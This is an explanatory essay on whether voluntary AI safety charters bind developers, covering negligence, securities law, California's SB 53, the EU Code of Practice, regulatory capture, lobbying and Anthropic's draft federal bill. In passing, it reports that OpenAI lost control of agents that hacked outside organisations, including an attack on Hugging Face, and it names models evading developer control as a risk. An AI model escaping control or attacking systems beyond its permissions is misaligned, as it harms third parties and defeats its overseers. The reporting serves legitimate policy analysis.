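Voluntary standards can help show what counts as reasonable care. If most developers hire outside testers before a release, a developer that does not will have to explain why. But following industry practice is not a complete defence. In the 1932 American case of the *T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An industry therefore cannot protect itself simply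 by agreeing on a weak charter.

A company's own rule usually carries less weight in court than the practice of its industry. Many courts let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rule but do not treat the breach as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law does.

Several families have sued AI developers for negligence over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later alleged that the company had relaxed its own rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about self-harm. In another case, a federal judge allowed a mother's negligence claim against Character.AI to go ahead, but the parties settled before the court decided what a reasonable developer would have done.

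### Statements to investors

American securities law forbids false or misleading statements that would matter to an investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek fines and bar executives from running public companies. Investors can sue for their losses, but under the main anti-fraud rule they must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused the loss. The rule also covers private companies, so a venture capital fund could use it to sue a start-up.

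Charters tend to be a weak basis for claims that a company misled its investors. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. The court regarded such a code as inherently aspirational. Massey Energy, a coal company, had made more specific claims about its accident rates and safety record before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. A judge let its investors' case proceed, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million.

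A developer takes little legal risk by telling investors that it puts safety first, but much more by falsely claiming that an outside laboratory has tested a model. The SEC's first AI cases, in 2024, were about exaggerated claims of using AI, not broken promises about model safety. The two investment advisers involved paid a total of $400,000.

### Writing the promise into law

A legislature can copy a voluntary promise into a statute. The Accord's signatories suggested that this might one day make sense. Every company the statute covers then owes the duty, whether or not it signed the original promise. An authority only has to prove a breach of the statute, and the statute sets the remedy.

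Legislators can also let companies write the text themselves, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. The European Union instead combined the AI Act's broad duties with a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, starting in July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments. The drafters held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later it issued an opinion that the Code met the requirements of the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

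The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories in the first wave. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

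Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, and its drafters expected there to be about 5 to 15 of them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments:

1. Write, follow and update a safety framework.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model.
3. Analyse those risks, partly by testing the model.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
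5. Put safety measures in place.
6. Protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and intrusion.
7. Send the AI Office a report on each model.
8. Give named parts of the company responsibility for risk, with adequate resources.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of this comes from existing company practice. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes the Code's frameworks as another name for the safety policies developers had written for themselves.

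The fourth commitment resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. A signatory can continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under a purely voluntary framework, but it must justify them and show the AI Office the unredacted text.

The chapter also specifies some duties that the Act leaves vague. Where the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", the Code gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the five-day category much more easily than it fits SB 53's definition of a critical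 incident.

#### What signing changes

The Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 55, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a provider complies unless they can show otherwise, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

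The Code imposes no legal obligations of its own, so missing its five-day deadline is not automatically unlawful. The Commission would have to find that the company had delayed unduly. But a company that had accepted five days as reasonable would struggle to defend taking three weeks.

In practice, signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other providers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. A company that had kept its commitments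 would presumably ask for a reduction.

The Commission could go further and give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, but its 2025 opinion did not do that. The AI Act doesn't explain what general validity would mean for a company that had never signed the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

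The investigation may also settle a dispute about scope. The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, including development before release, but lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. If they are right, the Code cannot fill that gap, because the Commission maintains that the Code does not extend the Act.

### One promise, broken and withdrawn

Suppose an American developer announces in January that an independent laboratory will test every new frontier model before release. It repeats the promise in its SB 53 framework, in a report to investors, and in contracts with a bank and a federal agency. It has also signed the EU's Code. In June it releases a model in America and Europe without any outside testing. A month later the model shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers an injury that a competent outside test would probably have prevented.

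In a second version, the company announces in May that it will no longer use outside testers and explains why. It updates its framework and withdraws from the Code, which any signatory may do at any time. It then releases the same model in June, with the same result.

| Route | Releases without testing | Withdraws the promise, then releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Strong case if the promise influenced customers | Mostly gone, unless the company hid the change or had already decided on it while still advertising the tests |
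| Contract with the bank | The bank can claim its losses | Unchanged, unless the contract lets the developer alter the term |
| Government contract | The agency can claim, and false bills may bring triple damages | The contract claim survives; openness about the change makes fraud harder to prove |
| Negligence | The injured patient can cite the broken promise as evidence | Survives, because the duty of care never depended on the promise |
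| Securities law | Investors may have a claim if the statement was knowingly false and they lost money | Mostly gone for anyone who invested after the announcement |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General can seek a penalty | Gone, if the company published the new framework properly |
| EU AI Act | The company has departed from the Code and needs another way to show compliance | The Act's duties survive, but not the commitment to use an outsider |

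Withdrawing the promise defeats most claims that depend on the company having said something untrue, but it has much less effect on claims where the company owed somebody a duty anyway. The old promise might even help the patient, because it suggests that the developer knew outside testing was useful and could have afforded it.

The developer can also still face a deception claim if it decided in March to skip the tests but left the promise on its website until May, because it misled everyone who relied on the promise in between. Customers who had already paid might also have an argument. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information and then changed its policy. The FTC considered it unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Nobody has established that the same reasoning covers a promise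 to test an AI model.

European law gives the promise limited protection. The Act requires model evaluations but not outside audits, as The Decoder pointed out when the Code's first draft appeared. If the developer withdrew from the Code, it could test the model itself and try to persuade the Commission that this was enough.

Even a signatory can sometimes skip outside testing. The Code makes an exception for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, and another for a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that used either exception would comply with the Code but break the simpler promise on its website.

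### Does legal exposure make companies promise less?

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and the other routes can do the same for any public promise. The Hewlett-Packard decision directly favors vague wording, and OpenAI has already relied on ambiguous wording in its answer to the Midas Project.

The lists of signatories provide some evidence that legal exposure deters companies. Six companies joined the White House Accord, which has no penalties, but only three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the whole of the EU's Code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. However, xAI signed the safety chapter, omitting only the other two, and Nvidia, which is not listed as a signatory, mainly sells chips. The companies therefore appear less reluctant to make safety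 promises than the totals suggest.

The Code's provisions on external testing became weaker in some ways and more specific in others during drafting. The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, and it named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final version drops that mention of the AI Office and adds the two exceptions, but it also specifies the qualifications evaluators need and the access they should get, and describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the European Commission's third draft to ten in the final version, although drafters can lower the count by merging clauses without removing any requirements.

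Anthropic has kept its legal and voluntary promises separate. Before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it removed the policy's promise to pause. This sequence fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and there is no direct evidence that fear of liability contributed.

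Losing a promise matters only if the company would have kept it, or at least tried to. Developers have often neglected their most demanding promises, so a narrower promise may be worth more than a broad one if customers can rely on it. Losing ambitious goals would matter more. One such goal helped Anthropic's staff build better defences against jailbreaks, but a lawyer worried about liability might have removed it from the draft.

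Legislators can limit this problem by making silence burdensome or unlawful. In the early days of privacy enforcement, a website could avoid breaking promises by making none. California closed that gap in 2004 by requiring commercial websites that collected personal information to publish a privacy policy. Many companies responded with policies that permitted almost anything. SB 53 requires developers to cover certain topics but leaves them much the same freedom. The EU encourages companies to accept the Code's more specific promises by requiring those that refuse to prove their compliance from scratch.

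## Do charters let the industry write its own rules?

A company that writes its own charter is by definition writing its own rules. OpenAI drafted the OpenAI Charter, Microsoft is drafting the code for its models, and the six companies behind the White House Accord are due to set the standards their auditors will apply. Critics usually make the larger claim that charters also help the industry weaken the law or put it off altogether.

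### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal. He treated regulation as a product that companies acquire from politicians, and thought it operates "primarily" for the industry's benefit. His view challenged the common assumption that governments regulate to correct market failures. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new national carrier start up since 1938.

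Suppose a rule makes 100 million customers pay five companies an extra $100 million a year, split evenly. Each company gains $20 million and each customer loses $1, so the companies will hire lobbyists, while most customers will never hear of the rule. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Once organised, companies can finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office.

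Safety rules for frontier AI fit the pattern fairly well. A handful of companies would pay for a strict rule, while everyone would benefit from a somewhat smaller chance of disaster.

Stigler "overclaims", as a later ProMarket retrospective puts it, using his most famous line as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can do good overall and still favour big companies. For example, drug regulators require proof that a new medicine is safe and works, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. Both versions are now usually called capture, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

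*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more carefully. A policy outcome counts only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. If legislators pass a bad law that no company wanted, they have made a mistake, but it isn't capture. It also isn't capture if a company persuades them to pass a good law.

By this definition, a company's own charter cannot be capture, because no policymaker adopted it, but it can contribute to capture if it leads policymakers to pass a weaker law than they otherwise would, or no law at all.

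### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical principles to look responsible or to ward off regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes one of his examples. At a conference in 2018, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

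Wagner proposes conditions that a serious ethics scheme should meet, rather than concluding that companies should give up on ethics. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and someone independent should oversee the scheme. The company should explain its decisions and justify its choice of standards. The scheme should not replace fundamental rights, and it should state what happens when it conflicts with the law. The Accord only partly meets the oversight condition, because it provides for outside auditors but lets each company choose its own.

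Industry influence can also weaken a charter that a government commissions. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to draft ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger later wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry members had objected to the term "red lines", and he called the result ethics washing.

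Despite the weaker guidelines, the EU's AI Act now bans social scoring, with fines for companies that do it. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. A legislature can still ban a practice that a charter left out, although firmer guidelines might have brought the ban on social scoring sooner.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which reduces ethics to things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes and then dismisses moral philosophy along with them. This would weaken the case of the industry's critics, because they rely on ethical arguments themselves. Nobody can show that a policy goes against the public interest without some view of what the public interest is.

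To prove ethics washing, a critic has to show that the company's conduct stayed the same, which is harder than showing that its principles are vague. The charge doesn't fit voluntary promises that changed conduct, such as the policy that led Anthropic to screen for requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### What people in the policy process report

Companies conduct most of their lobbying in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who see it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American advocacy groups, think tanks and funders, and four with European and British policy specialists. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

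The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two other researchers then independently sorted the anonymised answers into categories. The answers cover five main channels:

- **Setting the agenda.** Experts raised this in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies tell lawmakers that regulation would cost the United States its race with China, or steer them towards some risks and away from others.
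- **Supplying expertise.** Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and can choose what to reveal. Experts in nine interviews described companies managing information in this way. In seven, they spoke of the status that technology executives enjoy with politicians.
- **Drafting text.** Companies press for particular wording. One European expert said that they had sought a broad open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and a higher computing threshold, which would have covered fewer models.
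- **Funding research and campaigns.** Ten interviews covered influence over universities, which often need companies' money and computers to study large models. One expert mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI.
- **Moving staff.** Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. Experts disagreed about how common such moves were in AI, but several expected more once there were rules to interpret.

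In this evidence, charters appear mainly as examples of agenda-setting. Experts cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments, and one said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Safety frameworks support this, since companies wrote them before California made them compulsory. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful. Legislators have good reason to copy a useful practice that companies have invented, but they may also overlook measures that no company has proposed, such as a licence that a regulator can refuse.

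Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. One of them said rules could hardly matter as a barrier to entry when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, but they do not measure how much policy changed as a result. Because the interviewer supplied a list of channels, some experts may have agreed to items they would not have raised themselves. The sample was not random, and the researchers left out influence that might have benefited the public.

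In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. They identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms and think policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency. The most common categories are shaping public debate and what they call elusion of the law, which includes breaking privacy, copyright and competition laws. Their count covers a wider range of conduct than the interview study does, including lawbreaking that evades regulation without necessarily weakening it.

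### Lobbying and campaign money

The campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, counted 120 percent more lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 than in 2022. Industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists in the 2023 count. In Brussels, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry.

Frontier developers spent little directly on lobbying at first, but their spending grew quickly. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Federal disclosures show that each company spent roughly $3 million in 2025.

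The AI industry also tries to influence legislation by funding election campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

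So the industry is divided, and each side's spending partly offsets the other's. But people who work for neither kind of company have no comparable fund. Both sides also choose which politicians to help, and a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may hesitate to sponsor a bill.

Companies can publicly support regulation while privately opposing it. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the previous year to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. OpenAI largely succeeded, but the final Act contains separate duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

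### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document that never mentions Anthropic and leaves blanks for matters such as the size of the penalties. The draft was last edited on 29 September, the day the company signed the Accord.

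The draft has five main elements:

1. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and uses a revenue test of $500 million to pick out the largest developers.
2. Those developers must publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.
3. Evaluators register with the Department of Commerce. A developer may pay its own evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours from the end of its assessment to report it.
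4. If Commerce wants to stop the release or use of a model, it has to persuade a federal court in Washington, whose order would initially last 45 days.
5. States lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. They keep their laws on matters such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met this test, because although OpenAI had lost control of its agents, they seem to have injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. Commerce would have had to show that something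 far worse was about to happen.

#### The critics' case

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under that bill, a federal official would license evaluators and could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects evaluators in such a market to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price.

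The blocking procedure drew the angriest response. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, so a judge with no particular knowledge of AI would have to choose between the government's account of a model and the developer's. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

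Hashim finds the two bills broadly similar on state law, as both would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That might defeat requests like Florida's for an injunction against OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no federal agency or official other than Commerce could suspend a model under the draft.

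The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Its computing threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover more models. Hashim also praises its provisions on companies' security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research.

#### The company's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied publicly within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants to become law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

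He conceded most on state law. He said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic (2026) had said in its June Advanced AI Framework that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the states. The framework also listed licensing evaluators among the functions a federal law might take over, but the draft had no licensing provisions.

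Cimino defended the threshold for blocking a model by pointing out that it came directly from Californian law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion to define the risks that a developer has to plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses similar figures to limit when the government may step in. A high threshold matters more in the draft because it could leave a dangerous model running, while in SB 53 it excuses companies from some paperwork. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

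On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He too said that some congressional offices had asked for it.

#### Is this capture?

Congressional offices asked a developer for legal text, presumably because the developer understood the subject better than they did. This isn't capture as Wei and colleagues define it, or not yet, because no policy has come of it, but it is good evidence of how capture could happen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the general problem: policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant technology companies that have a stake in the answer. Congress made itself more dependent on such help in 1995, when it stopped funding its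 own Office of Technology Assessment.

Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want a judge involved. President Trump had told federal agencies to drop its models after a dispute over surveillance and weapons, and Hashim describes the company as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse a power to block models, but he thinks a government facing a catastrophic risk must be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. The same clause can protect a company from an unfair order and protect its revenue from a fair one, so it is better to judge the clause by its likely effects than by the company's motives.

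Like Anthropic, OpenAI has its own draft. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Semafor has reported that developers and advocacy groups were commenting on a Senate bill before the public had seen its text. Disagreements with Anthropic later put that bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If this is right, one company had considerable influence over the bill, although a company can hold up a bill for being too weak or too strict.

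### Binding law can be captured too

The draft bill makes it hard to argue that industry capture is a reason to prefer law to charters. Anthropic was trying to write a statute, and a company that manages to do so gains something a charter could not give it.

Licensing is one way the industry could shape the rules in its favour. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Rivals and investors accused him of trying to shut out competitors. The worry has some basis, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A licence that cost $5 million a year would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. The American state laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

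There is little sign that frontier developers have pursued this route vigorously. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to seek such barriers in recent decades. It expects more trouble from other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, which might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition by AI. The paper argues for private governance, so stressing the dangers of a central regulator helps its case. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the companies making them would benefit from having no regulator.

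Weak thresholds and preemption are the more likely routes for frontier AI, and preemption could do more damage. If the industry persuaded Congress to pass a weak reporting duty as a floor, developers would still owe slightly more than before, but the same duty passed as a ceiling would override stricter state laws and could leave the public worse off than with no federal law. A charter can't override state law, so however self-serving the Accord's control standards turn out to be, SB 53 will still apply to every company that signed it.

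A captured law is also harder to get rid of than a captured charter. A legislature can override a weak charter by passing a statute, but to replace a weak statute it has to overcome opposition from the companies that benefit, which may by then have organised their business around that statute.

Laws are harder for industry to capture than charters, so these points don't favour charters. A company needs nobody's agreement to write itself a lenient charter, but to get a lenient law it has to win votes from legislators who also hear from its opponents. Lawmakers weakened New York's RAISE Act considerably under industry influence, but it still obliges large developers to report critical incidents and to follow a published framework. A partly captured law like this one requires more of developers than the Accord does, and it doesn't displace anything stronger.

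### Safeguards against capture

Both charters and laws can include protections against capture. The difference lies mostly in who can insist on them.

| Safeguard | In a charter | In binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Open drafting | The author may publish a draft and invite comments | US agencies must usually publish proposed rules and answer significant comments, but Congress has no such duty for bills |
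| Public-interest seats | The author decides whom to invite | A statute can reserve seats on a board or advisory committee |
| Independent audit | The company usually picks and pays the auditor | A statute can license auditors, set their standards and decide who assigns them |
| Conflict rules | The company writes and enforces its own | Statutes can restrict lobbying by former officials and require disclosure |
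| Judicial review | A court has no rule to review | A court can strike down an agency's rule that is arbitrary or exceeds its powers |

The best recent example in favour of open drafting came about by accident. Anthropic's draft circulated privately until Politico published it on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, critics had gone through it clause by clause and the company had promised to revise the part on state law. The private readers in Congress may have raised the same objections, but the company made its public concession in response to the public criticism.

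An invitation to comment doesn't guarantee much influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined nearly 1,700 comments on American agency rules and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. One expert in the interview study thought that the period before anyone writes a proposal is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like, and that powerful companies may be more involved then. The EU gave more than 1,000 participants a say in its Code of Practice, but model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

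Reserved seats help only if their holders can affect the result. Metzinger had a seat on the European expert group and still lost the argument over red lines. A minority could do more with the right to publish a dissent alongside the main text, or with money to hire its own technical staff.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what makes audits work. The law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and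 the factories they inspected then polluted less.

Anthropic's draft forbids a developer to make an evaluator's fee depend on the result, but the evaluator still has a larger incentive to be lenient, which is to keep the client. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) warned of this risk in a related scheme, where private regulators that sell their services to AI companies might help them cheat on the government's goals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the paper's two authors. The companies that signed the Accord could voluntarily adopt the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors, but they would have to keep agreeing to it after a bad report.

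Even legally binding conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members for one, but both can immediately work for a developer and advise its lobbyists. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes much further by obliging governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists binding rules on contact between government and industry among the lessons researchers draw from tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil. Full separation would be harder in AI because only developers can show officials an unreleased model, whereas health officials could learn about smoking without the tobacco companies' help. Wei and colleagues therefore put much emphasis on building expertise in government and civil society, so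 that officials can check what companies tell them. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough.

Companies can seek judicial review too, and they can usually better afford it. A developer can challenge a strict rule in court for years, whereas an advocacy group that thinks a rule is too weak must first show that the rule injures it or its members. Courts also review agency actions much more closely than legislation. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft word for word, a judge could strike it down only for violating the Constitution.
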